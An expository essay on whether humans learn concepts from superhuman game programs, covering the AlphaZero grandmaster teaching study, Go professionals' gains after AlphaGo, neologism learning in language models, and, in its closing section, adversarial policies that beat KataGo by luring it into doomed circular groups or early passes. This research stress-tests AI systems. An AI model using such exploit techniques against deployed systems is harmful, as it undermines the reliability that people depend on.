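To decide which layers to search, Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. For each layer they computed the *rank* of the activations, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary. If every position's activations were a mixture of the same two patterns, the rank would be 2 no matter how many positions they used. They used 17,184 positions, more than the number of activations in any layer, so that the sample size would not limit the rank.

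| | Raw input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters' games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Maximum possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games have 412 more directions than human games in layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, a difference of about 5 percent. They have 227 more in layer 23, which produces the move probabilities. The researchers searched for concepts in these two layers, a sensible choice because McGrath and colleagues had been unable to explain most of the patterns they found in AlphaZero's later layers.

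Schut and colleagues treat the rank as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. They note that AlphaZero's games have a slightly lower rank than human games in the raw input, so the extra directions don't come simply from a greater variety of boards. That check is fairly weak, because the input rank mostly reflects which pieces appear on which squares, and a game can combine ordinary placements in a very unusual way. The extra directions might be new concepts or the network's responses to positions that people rarely reach.

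### Filtering for teachable and novel concepts

The first filter tests whether a weaker network can learn the concept from examples. For each vector, the researchers collected more positions in which the chosen line scores higher along v than a rejected line at every step. They split these at random into a training set and a test set. The student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20 percent of the concept's positions. The researchers trained it to imitate the finished program's move probabilities on the training set, then counted how often the two agreed on the test set.

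For comparison, the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the published results, students learned a concept faster from its examples than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, a student handled the concept's positions as well as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. However, students trained on a concept's examples also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. Some of what they learned must therefore have been general chess skill, and the same could be true of people who study the examples.

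This stage removed 97.6 percent of the vectors. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to their rule for selecting a student, which had to be a copy of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the finished program. They don't break the figure down further, so it can't be read as the share of AlphaZero's concepts that are impossible to teach. A vector might have been removed because no copy was a suitable student for it, or because it fitted only one position and was never a concept.

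The second filter measures novelty. Let h₁, …, hₖ be the main directions of the activations on human games, and a₁, …, aₖ the main directions on AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is

min |v − (β₁h₁ + … + βₖhₖ)|² − min |v − (γ₁a₁ + … + γₖaₖ)|²

Each term is the error left after approximating v with k building blocks, where β and γ are the best-fitting amounts of each block. A positive score means blocks from AlphaZero's games approximate v better than blocks from human games do. The researchers kept a vector only if its score was positive for every k they tried. This removed 27.1 percent of the vectors that had passed the first filter, leaving fewer than 2 percent of the original set.

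This test is biased in AlphaZero's favour because v came from positions in AlphaZero's games. We would expect building blocks from the same games to fit it slightly better, whether or not people know the concept. It would help to know how many vectors for familiar concepts, extracted in the same way, also pass. Both sets of building blocks come from AlphaZero's network, so the score compares how that network responds to two collections of games. Grandmasters know many ideas that they seldom play. A high score is therefore some evidence that a concept is rare in human play, but much weaker evidence that it is new to strong players.

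### What the grandmasters did

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, names the four players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four are current or former world champions of some kind. Kramnik had worked on the earlier AlphaZero study, so he at least knew AlphaZero's style of play well.

In the first phase, each player tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases and gave each player a different set of concepts. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the players worked at home, with two hours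 for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third. An answer counted as wrong if the player chose the right move for the wrong reasons.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The 2025 version gives the last entry as 7 of 15, but it also reports a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16 and the 44 percent in the preprint. Neither version gives a total, but the rows add up to 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 52 (or 51) after, a rise from 25 percent to about 46 percent. If every puzzle were independent and equally hard, chance would produce a difference this large about 3 percent of the time. Real puzzles vary more than that, so the evidence is weaker than this figure suggests.

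Results also varied by concept, with players improving on eight of the 13, staying level on three and getting worse on two. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The average matches the table, but the standard error looks too small. Eight gains, three ties and two losses that average 0.85 should give a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain could still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger one.

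### A concept a grandmaster learned and one that did not take

The paper's fullest example comes from the ninth move of a game. To bring White's bishop into play, the grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first puts it two squares further along the same diagonal, on g5. Black attacks it by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. Each side has made one extra move, and the only difference from the grandmaster's position is that Black's pawn is on h6.

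That small difference matters a few moves later in AlphaZero's plan, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, or nine points for six by the usual count. Black has castled by then, and the advanced pawn leaves a weakness in front of the king. White continues to bring out pieces and stands better. With the pawn still on h7, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who trained on this concept solved none of its four puzzles in the first phase and two of four in the third.

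Another puzzle for the same concept looks different. White moves the queen to d2, preparing to sacrifice a pawn on b4, directly in front of White's own king. The aim is to gain space and open up the position at a bad time for Black. The grandmaster called the idea useful but "not natural". Schut and colleagues describe the common thread as using the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces, often through an unusual sacrifice, but they admit that it may not be clear exactly what unites the two puzzles. They also calculated how the concept's vector relates to the vectors of known concepts, and found links to space and to recapturing pieces. Those ideas are so general that they would fit a large share of chess positions.

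Schut and colleagues' preprint also describes a concept that a player did not learn. In one puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero advances a pawn on the right-hand side of the board to g4, at move 33. In another, it advances the pawn on the far left to a4, at move 18. Pawns never move backwards, so neither move can be undone, and whether each is good depends on details elsewhere on the board. A student would have to work out what the two situations have in common, with no name or explanation to help. The player may have failed because the concept is too difficult for people, because four examples were too few, or because the vector never stood for one idea, and the result doesn't show which.

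### What the improvement could mean

The Lichess post objects that a grandmaster may know a concept well and still miss the move. Every strong player knows about provoking a weakness in front of the enemy king. But to play the bishop to g5, a player also has to see that the queen sacrifice several moves later works only with the pawn on h6. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* suggests that the players missed such moves because AlphaZero calculates better, and that weighing several ideas against each other is often harder than finding them.

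This explains the low scores in the first phase well, but it explains the later rise less well, because an hour of study would not make a world champion much better at calculating. The players must have learned something, unless their third-phase puzzles happened to be easier. Random allocation gave neither phase a built-in advantage, but with only four puzzles per concept, luck could easily change a score by a puzzle or two.

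The grandmasters may have learned something simpler than a concept, which is to look for strange retreats and sacrifices after seeing a dozen solutions full of them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that the effect should be weaker in elite players than in ordinary ones because elite players already search for hidden ideas routinely. That is plausible, but they made the problem worse by never telling the players which puzzles belonged to the same concept. This made it easier to notice what AlphaZero's moves had in common than how the concepts differed.

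A comparison group could have settled much of this. Some grandmasters would have studied examples of the tested concepts, others would have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, and all of them would have taken the same final test. Schut and colleagues ran this comparison on their student networks but not on people, presumably because so few world champions are available to recruit. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sets a similar standard for machine teaching in general, requiring it to measurably improve people's performance beyond what they could achieve without it. The human study in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), on a problem-solving strategy for electrical circuits, had a similar design. One group taught themselves, another read explanations generated by a language model, and a third read short explanations by experts. The language model's explanations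 were not good enough, which a before-and-after test without the other groups could easily have failed to show.

Players could also have scored higher without necessarily playing better chess, by learning one copy of AlphaZero's move preferences and the ideas behind them. The researchers counted a puzzle as solved only if the player found AlphaZero's move, and for the right reasons. AlphaZero is far stronger than any person, so its move is usually at least as good as the alternatives. But the concepts came from positions where two very strong versions of the program chose different moves, which suggests that some of the decisions were close. AlphaZero's preferences also vary arbitrarily between copies. McGrath and colleagues saw identical training runs settle on opposite replies in the Ruy Lopez.

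*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test of whether someone has understood a machine's concept. The person predicts whether the concept is present in a new chess position, and the prediction is checked against the machine's own answer. To test the grandmasters this way, researchers would mix puzzles from several concepts and ask the players to sort them by concept. A player who had only become more adventurous would find more of AlphaZero's moves but would sort the puzzles no better than before.

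The choice of concepts also limits the conclusions. Schut and colleagues discarded every vector that an earlier copy of AlphaZero could not learn from examples. The study therefore cannot show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond people, since it was set up to avoid them. It sampled only the near end of the slope in Olah's curve, and did so unevenly, because the student had the same network design as the teacher. A concept that such a student learns easily might be very hard for a person, and vice versa. The method also assumes that a concept is a linear direction in the activations and that a single concept explains a whole plan, so it would miss more complex concepts.

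### Familiar concepts in a different order

In both versions of the paper, Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from human players mainly in which familiar concepts it applies to a position, how important it considers each one, and how it combines them. This explanation doesn't rely on concepts that nobody has thought of. Human players learn early that certain ideas belong to certain kinds of position, and that material and king safety come first. AlphaZero wasn't taught this, and it puts less emphasis on material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. Schut and colleagues also mention that people play to beat an opponent who may be tired or short of time, while AlphaZero's training rewards only the best move.

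In the terms used so far, these are reweighted concepts. Chess books cover the ideas in the published examples, such as luring a pawn forward, giving up a queen for long-term pressure and moving an attack to the other wing. AlphaZero, however, uses them in positions where a trained player would not consider them. Reweighting also helps explain how a grandmaster could improve after an hour with a few puzzles, because learning to consider a known idea more often is easier than learning a new one.

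Schut and colleagues caution that any description in words will make a concept sound familiar, because the words already stand for familiar ideas. A new concept might look like an odd mixture of space, recapture and sacrifice, just as someone without the word "checkmate" might describe it as an attack on a king with nowhere to go. Researchers could investigate this by trying to rebuild AlphaZero's vectors from the vectors of known chess concepts and measuring what is left over. A large remainder that still helped to predict AlphaZero's moves would be much better evidence of a new concept than the current examples are.

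### Later work on chess

Nobody appears to have repeated the grandmaster study. AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, so an outside group could not redo the extraction exactly. The players' individual answers are also private. But Schut and colleagues published the puzzles, so anyone with access to strong players could repeat the teaching part and add a comparison group.

Because Leela Chess Zero is open source, other researchers can try similar methods on it. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, also compared chosen lines with rejected ones, but separated Leela's activations into features that the two lines share and features that distinguish them. His examples, which he says he cherry-picked, concern the safety of pieces and threats by rooks, both already familiar to chess players. The features were also poor at identifying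 the chosen lines. A probe trained on all of them had a precision of 58 percent and a recall of 57 percent, when guessing would give about 50 percent for each. He did not test whether people could learn anything from the features.

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models to explain why Stockfish prefers one move to another. The explanations used motifs, written as short programs that return true or false for any position. A good motif should be true in positions that follow the better move and false in positions that follow a worse one. They tested each motif on new good positions, new bad positions, and new bad positions that closely resemble the good ones, and scored it by the lowest of the three accuracies.

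When asked directly, the models mostly pointed to accidental details. For example, one motif from Anthropic's Fable 5 checked only whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5. Fable 5 averaged 3.1 percent. Press and Golubev then had each model build a list of motifs that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones, and choose its explanations from that list. Fable 5's average rose to 29.6 percent, the best of the eight models but still below the average of about 35 percent that tossing a coin for each position would get on this measure. Fifteen titled players compared the two kinds of explanation and preferred the ones from the lists 60 percent of the time, but the margin of error includes an even split.

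Stockfish's reasons may still be describable in human terms. When Press and Golubev picked the best motif for each position with hindsight, from those that all eight models had selected, the average rose to 66 percent. Much of the failure therefore came from choosing the wrong motifs, and a better list might raise the average further. Their score measures whether a motif separates good positions from bad, and they do not claim that Stockfish reasons this way. Some of the motifs are unfamiliar but easy to state. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, proposed counting material only in the rectangle from c3 to f6 and requiring a lead of two points there, which a club player could check in a few seconds.

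### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues taught with puzzles partly to avoid having to put the concepts into words. Been Kim, a member of that team, has since argued for inventing the words, in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025). The paper starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. It proposes neologisms for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn.

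They give three reasons for using new words. A word is much shorter than a description, and people can combine it with other words, as "house" gives "houseboat" and "courthouse". Words also have to be useful in many situations, which keeps them at a practical level of detail, between a list of every activation and a vague summary. Finally, a new word makes people less likely to mistake a model's concept for a familiar one. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single activation that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Calling it "sentiment" invites the assumption that it matches the human idea, while an invented name would be a reminder that it may differ in ways nobody has checked.

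Hewitt and colleagues largely accept the objection that existing words can describe any concept at length, but reply that long descriptions are too clumsy to think with. To the objection that larger models will converge on human concepts anyway, they answer that the gap may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but that superhuman machines will probably widen it, because "by definition, we do not yet know how to do what we can't". That doesn't follow, since people can be unable to do something because they calculate too slowly, as the endgame tablebases show, and not because they lack a concept. They also cite the grandmaster study as showing that AlphaZero's concepts were "alien, but learnable", which is a stronger claim than a small study without a comparison group can support.

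Their method adds a new word to a language model, which represents each word as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The researchers adjust only the new word's embedding. They train it on pairs of answers, one to encourage and one to discourage, so the word comes to stand for the difference between them. Schut and colleagues used chosen and rejected lines of play in much the same way.

Hewitt and colleagues tried to capture a machine's own concept by training a new word for what Google's small model Gemma rates as "good". Gemma wrote several answers to each request and rated them, and the researchers trained the word on the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers. When they used the new word to ask for extremely "good" answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for answers that were extremely not "good". The effect is modest, partly because Gemma gives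 nearly everything a 4. When asked for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma gave an effusive answer for "good" and refused to help for "not good". Those tendencies are easy to describe in English, so the experiment doesn't yet show a need for the new word.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the method more thoroughly in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). For seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers, the new words produced on average 92 percent of the change seen in the training examples. The researchers then asked the model what each word meant. Using its description in place of the word produced 83 percent of the change, so the descriptions were usually accurate enough to act on.

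In one of those accounts, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for a word that Hewitt and colleagues had trained it to understand as a single-sentence answer. When they requested "a lack answer", Gemma's average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median reply from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model that had never seen the new word, fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*, because they have the same effect on the models but seem unrelated to a human reader. Everybody shares the concept of brevity, so only the label is strange, and it may be a quirk of similar training, since both models come from Google.

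Researchers came closer to an unfamiliar concept with a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign higher probability, a property that doesn't match any human category neatly. Gemma could learn the property through the word, but generally not from examples in the prompt. One model can therefore learn a concept from another without anyone putting it into human terms, but the experiment did not test whether people could learn it too.

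## What Go professionals learned from superhuman programs

Go offers much more evidence than the experiment with four chess grandmasters. A whole profession began training with superhuman programs within a few years, and databases hold millions of professional moves from before and after that change. However, these players learned from the programs' outputs, not their internals.

### Move 37

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. Its most famous move, the 37th of the second game, was a *shoulder hit*, a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it towards the edge.

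*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) quotes David Silver of DeepMind on why the move looked wrong. Players learn to make shoulder hits on the third or fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo made this one on the fifth. A stone that high lets the opponent secure territory underneath it, which players thought was too much to give away. Some suspected the operator had misplaced the stone. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that DeepMind's engineers estimated the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and later called AlphaGo creative.

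Silver says the stone AlphaGo played at move 37 became part of a pattern in the middle of the board that won the game. A later analysis with KataGo, a superhuman open-source program, suggests it was less decisive. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) found that AlphaGo's winning chances rose most sharply at move 50. AlphaGo played the odd-numbered moves, so move 50 was Lee's and was probably a mistake. Move 37 may have helped set up that mistake.

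Players can now describe move 37 in ordinary Go terms. In *what was so great about move 37*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, one contributor describes it as a well-known shape played further from the edge than usual. Silver says that players now consider the idea reasonable. The move is a good example of a reweighted concept, since people already knew the shoulder hit and AlphaGo used it where they would not have.

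Silver also says that AlphaGo Zero, the later version that learned only by self-play, discovered the *joseki*, the standard sequences that human players learn for the corners of the board. Over the same 40 days of training, it dropped some of them for its own. This resembles the right-hand side of Olah's curve, where a program first approaches human concepts and then moves away from them. But two players can prefer different sequences for the same reasons, so new joseki don't necessarily mean new concepts.

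### Seven decades of professional moves

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021 to see how far their play had changed. It used only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work suggested that most learning from AI happens there.

KataGo was the judge. For each position, the researchers compared the winning chances after KataGo's preferred move, W_K, with those after the human move, W_H:

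quality = 100 − (W_K − W_H)

A move that lowers the player's chances from 55 to 52 percent scores 97. (KataGo misjudges some circular groups, as the next section describes, but these hardly ever arise so early in a game.)

A game's novelty score was 60 minus the number of the first move that created a sequence nobody in the database had played before. If the tenth move was the first new one, the game scored 50.

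The quality of professionals' moves changed little between 1950 and 2016, then clearly rose. Novelty had been falling, as expected when the stock of past games keeps growing, but it rose sharply after 2016–17. The table gives the average differences in quality from an ordinary move before AlphaGo, in percentage points, after adjusting for the player and the move number.

| | Before AlphaGo | After AlphaGo |
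|---|---|---|
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

New moves improved more than familiar ones but remained about 0.1 points behind them in quality, contrary to Scientific American's report that new moves had come to add more to quality. Each game has only one such move, so better new moves can directly account for very little of the average gain. They may have helped indirectly by leading to positions that players handled better, but Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

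How much 0.6 points matters is also debatable. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025), by the competitive Go player TuesdayBornWhale, argues that the study's data suggest a minimal effect on human performance. But the gain is fairly large compared with the room for improvement. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) examined 750,990 professional moves from 2015 to 2019 and found that the average move had left the player's winning probability 2.47 points lower than the program's choice would have. That gap shrank by 0.76 points, or about 30 percent, after a strong program became publicly available.

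Games against the programs could test more directly how much professionals have improved. In 2026, the top Korean player Shin Jinseo beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap, which Lantz compares to one extra move at the start in *go lives*. Without a similar match from before AlphaGo, the result can't show how much professionals have improved.

### Memorised moves or better judgement

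Players might have improved simply by memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the 40 percent or so of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still improved after AlphaGo.
- They looked at later positions. By move 21, 99 percent of games had left every recorded sequence, yet quality also rose for moves 21 to 50.
- They looked at replies to an opponent's first departure from KataGo's choices, where a memorised line would have run out. Those replies improved too.
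- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, dated just before AlphaGo. If players had been copying such games, their moves would no longer have counted as new, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

These tests are good evidence that players did more than memorise whole openings, but they are weaker at ruling out memorisation of smaller patterns. The whole board can be new even when every corner follows a joseki that both players have memorised. A player who had memorised another program's top move, or KataGo's second choice, would also count as having departed from KataGo. A better test would measure improvement at points where the local pattern is new as well.

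An earlier study suggests that the gains did not reach far into the game. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, used a different program, Leela Zero, to evaluate about 1.36 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. Moves 1 to 50 improved, but moves 51 to 140 did not. Professionals lose most to the programs in the middle of the game, so they had plenty left to learn there, and positions at that stage vary too much for anyone to prepare them in advance.

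This pattern fits both memorisation and new concepts that apply mainly to openings. Choi and colleagues also found the largest gains early in the game. They attribute the improvement mainly to fewer serious errors (moves that lose at least ten points) and to a smaller worst mistake in each game, which shrank by 4 to 7 points.

### When the gains appeared

Players could study AlphaGo's published games from 2016, but in the 2020 study their moves barely improved until after October 2017, when Leela Zero became publicly available. With an open-source program, they could enter any position, see the estimated winning chances for each move, and follow its predicted continuation. Professionals who could not use the programs during military service did not improve. This supports the idea that access to the programs mattered, although military service probably also reduced their ordinary practice.

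Shin and colleagues conclude that people gained little from watching the programs play but later learned from their reasoning. The word "reasoning" overstates what the tools provided. They showed which move was better and what might follow, but not what the better moves had in common. Players had to work that out themselves, and being able to check thousands of guesses may have helped as much as any single line of play.

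### More similar openings and more unsettled boards

Professionals' openings became more alike even as individual games became more novel. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied the first eight alternating moves in a corner in professional games from 2003 to 2021. For years, the four most common patterns together made up 8 to 13 percent of the total, but their share rose to as much as 37 percent after programs became available. The pattern that became the most popular had almost never appeared before 2017 but soon reached 18.7 percent.

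This doesn't contradict the rise in novelty, because players can combine a few corner patterns in many ways and play them in different orders. It also makes it more plausible that players memorised corners. Players spent less time on these moves and more on the later game, as we would expect if they had prepared the corners at home.

The strongest players converged most on the same patterns. By 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8 percent of those begun by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 percent of those begun by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that top players understand the new patterns better and so can use them more. But top players may simply have studied the programs harder, and the frequency of a pattern can't distinguish between these explanations.

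Over a longer period, the openings changed less than this suggests. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. The mix of first and second moves changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace soon returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. The main families of openings were still those players had established in the twentieth century. Self-taught programs had arrived at similar openings without human games, so Beheim sees this as convergence between people and AI. He adds that AlphaGo's play would have looked far stranger to players in 1916 than it did in 2016.

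That is some support for the natural abstraction hypothesis. But two opening moves are very weak evidence about the concepts behind them, because a program and a professional could both start near a corner and disagree about almost everything afterwards.

Cerioli and colleagues looked further into the game and found a change that resembles reweighting. They treated each group of connected stones and each disputed area as a point in a network. They measured how strongly two points were linked by adding stones at random and using KataGo to see whether the expected ownership of both shifted together. Points close to each other got more weight. The score for a position is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths, which is high when many parts of the board depend on one another.

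Professionals since 2016 leave more of the board unsettled than their predecessors did, which brings them close to Leela Zero on this measure. This is unlikely to be a by-product of playing better, because among ordinary players, stronger players leave less of the board unsettled. The change may also mean that the 2020 study missed some improvement in the middle of the game. If positions have become harder, players who lose as much per move as before may be playing better.

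The start of the change is hard to attribute to AI, however. The score began to rise after 2008, and Cerioli and colleagues link this rise to early programs such as Crazy Stone. Those programs were far weaker than professionals, who probably had little to learn from them. The score then peaked in 2016–2019 and settled at a higher level than before.

### What the improvement proves

Professionals play better openings than they used to, probably mainly because they have access to strong programs. The studies do not establish whether players learned new concepts, changed the weight they give to old ones or memorised patterns, and all three may have happened.

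If the gain came mostly from memory, it should disappear in unfamiliar positions. To test this, researchers could ask professionals to play from boards with a few stones already placed in odd spots, then compare those who had trained with the programs to those who had not. Few professionals now lack that training, but the military-service group shows that comparisons between the two kinds of players were once possible.

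Researchers could test for reweighting by trying to predict professional moves from a fixed list of human concepts, such as territory, influence in the centre and the safety of groups. If the list predicted moves equally well before and after AlphaGo, but with different weights, players would have needed no new concept. If no weights predicted the later moves well, but adding a concept vector from a program's network made those predictions as accurate as the ones for earlier moves, that would be much better evidence that players had added a concept. Researchers would still have to show that players could recognise the concept in new positions.

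### Moves without explanations

Players often get the programs' advice without an explanation. Beheim writes that learners are now told that one move used to be the usual reply, but another, first suggested by AI, is better. Choi and colleagues say that the programs cannot explain why certain patterns are better. A commenter under *how go players disempower themselves to ai*, another LessWrong post, complains that the programs' great strength makes them less useful for reviewing a game. None of these sources names a particular move that strong players use but cannot explain.

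Figures on how often players match the programs' moves are poor evidence of what the players learned. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals train by replicating AI moves, and that Shin Jinseo matches the program's choice over 37 percent of the time. But in the data from 1950 to 2021, professionals as a whole matched KataGo on about 40 percent of their first 60 moves, and most of those years came before superhuman programs existed. Professionals also deferred to authorities before then. In 1996, the great player Go Seigen criticised a popular eighth move in one opening, and Beheim found that the move vanished from professional play soon afterwards.

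Programs that explain themselves in words might help. Dharna and colleagues, citing a 2026 paper by Ma and colleagues, write that models can now justify their actions in English. But a fluent explanation may not match what the model computes, and Dharna and colleagues describe no test of whether it does.

Researchers could test an explanation by changing the factor it cites. If a model's explanation for a move is that it protects a weak group, they could add stones that make the group safe, or alter the activations that represent the weakness, and see whether the model still chooses the move. Teaching people with the explanations would be a separate test, because an explanation can help a player even if it misdescribes the computation behind the move.

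## How weak players beat superhuman Go programs with circular groups

The programs that professionals learned from also misjudge a kind of position that most beginners would handle correctly. KataGo, the program used to evaluate professional moves in the previous section, makes this mistake when its own stones form a closed ring around an opponent's stones. A player too weak to beat most amateurs can win almost every game against it by setting up such rings. This is the clearest example so far of an approximate concept, because the rules of Go determine whether the program's evaluation is correct.

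### Groups, liberties and safety

Stones in Go never move, but the opponent can capture them. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the grid form a *group*, and an empty point next to any of them is a *liberty*. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties. Three stones in an L shape have seven, because the empty point inside the L touches two stones but counts only once. The opponent captures a group by filling its last liberty, and all of its stones are then removed from the board.

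A group becomes permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called *eyes*. The rules forbid a move that leaves the player's own stones without liberties, unless the move captures something. So the opponent can't fill either eye while the other is open. A group without two eyes may still survive by capturing the stones around it first, and the side with more liberties usually wins that race.

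*A Local-Pattern Related Look-Up Table* (2022), a paper on solving Go problems by computer, defines a group as safe if the opponent cannot capture it under optimal play. Whether a group is safe therefore has a correct answer in every position, though finding it may take a lot of calculation. A *cyclic group* has stones that form a closed ring around other stones, and it follows the same rules as any other group.

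### Training a player to beat one program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversarial policy against a copy of KataGo whose network was kept fixed. The adversary learned much as KataGo had, except that it played against KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. Its tree search also used KataGo's network to choose KataGo's replies. The adversary could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights.

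The adversary's network started from random values and had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the KataGo network it was meant to beat. At first it would have lost every game against that network, so the researchers started it against an early, weak version of KataGo and switched to a stronger one whenever it won often enough. Later they also let KataGo search more, up to 131,072 visits per move.

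Wang and colleagues' first adversary exploited the way a game ends. Play stops when both sides pass, and this adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules it had trained on. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, but the trick stopped working by the time KataGo's search reached 32 visits per move. They blocked the trick with a hand-written rule against early passing and trained a second adversary, which learned to capture circular groups.

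Training the adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days, or 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It played about 1 million games in training, compared with KataGo's 57 million. An earlier version, trained with about half that computing power, won 94 percent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

### How the attack unfolds

An expert player on the team analysed a typical game, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary played poor moves from the start, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning rose above 90 percent before move 10. A strong human in KataGo's position would also have had a large advantage.

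At move 20, the adversary started a small white group in one quarter of the board that looked dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it played close to the edge, which left the centre to KataGo. From move 74, it used the small group to lure KataGo into encircling it. Over more than a hundred moves, KataGo's stones formed a closed loop around the group, while the adversary slowly surrounded the loop from outside.

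Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. The analyst thought that even someone who had played for a few months might have found the move. KataGo played elsewhere, and after move 189 the ring could not escape. In the sample games at 4,096 visits on the team's website, under *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary's wins were usually by more than 100 points. Its attack failed in two games, which it lost by 155 and 231 points because it had given up most of the board to set the attack up.

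KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates changed much more gradually. So the information needed to judge the position was on the board, and a far smaller network could make some use of it.

The games KataGo won are not good evidence that it recognised the danger either. In all ten that the analyst examined, KataGo had formed a ring or come within one stone of forming one. In four, the adversary missed a chance to capture the ring. In the other six, KataGo broke out or captured some of the surrounding stones, but usually with moves that would also make sense for a player tidying up a won game.

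### How much calculation helps

Wang and colleagues repeated the attack with different amounts of search for KataGo, while the adversary had 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

They estimate that this version of KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human from about 128 visits. At 512 visits, its estimated rating is more than 600 Elo points above the top human player's. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The attack's win rate at that setting comes from only 50 games, so it could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent, still far more than any human would score.

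Search makes KataGo harder to beat, but it relies on the same network. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, search corrects the error only if it reaches the capture or comes close to it. In each of ten games won by an earlier adversary, the expert found the last position where KataGo could still have won. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten positions with 1,600 visits, but with 500,000 it ranked a winning move first in eight.

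The finished adversary partly made up for this by setting longer traps. When KataGo had 10 million visits, its last chance to win came an average of 8.4 moves before the ring could be captured, compared with 6.4 moves when it had fewer visits. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo 1 billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost with 1 million visits per move. It still chose a losing move in all five. The main fault therefore seems to be in how the network evaluates positions, which more calculation can correct only in some cases.

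### A beginner can beat the adversary

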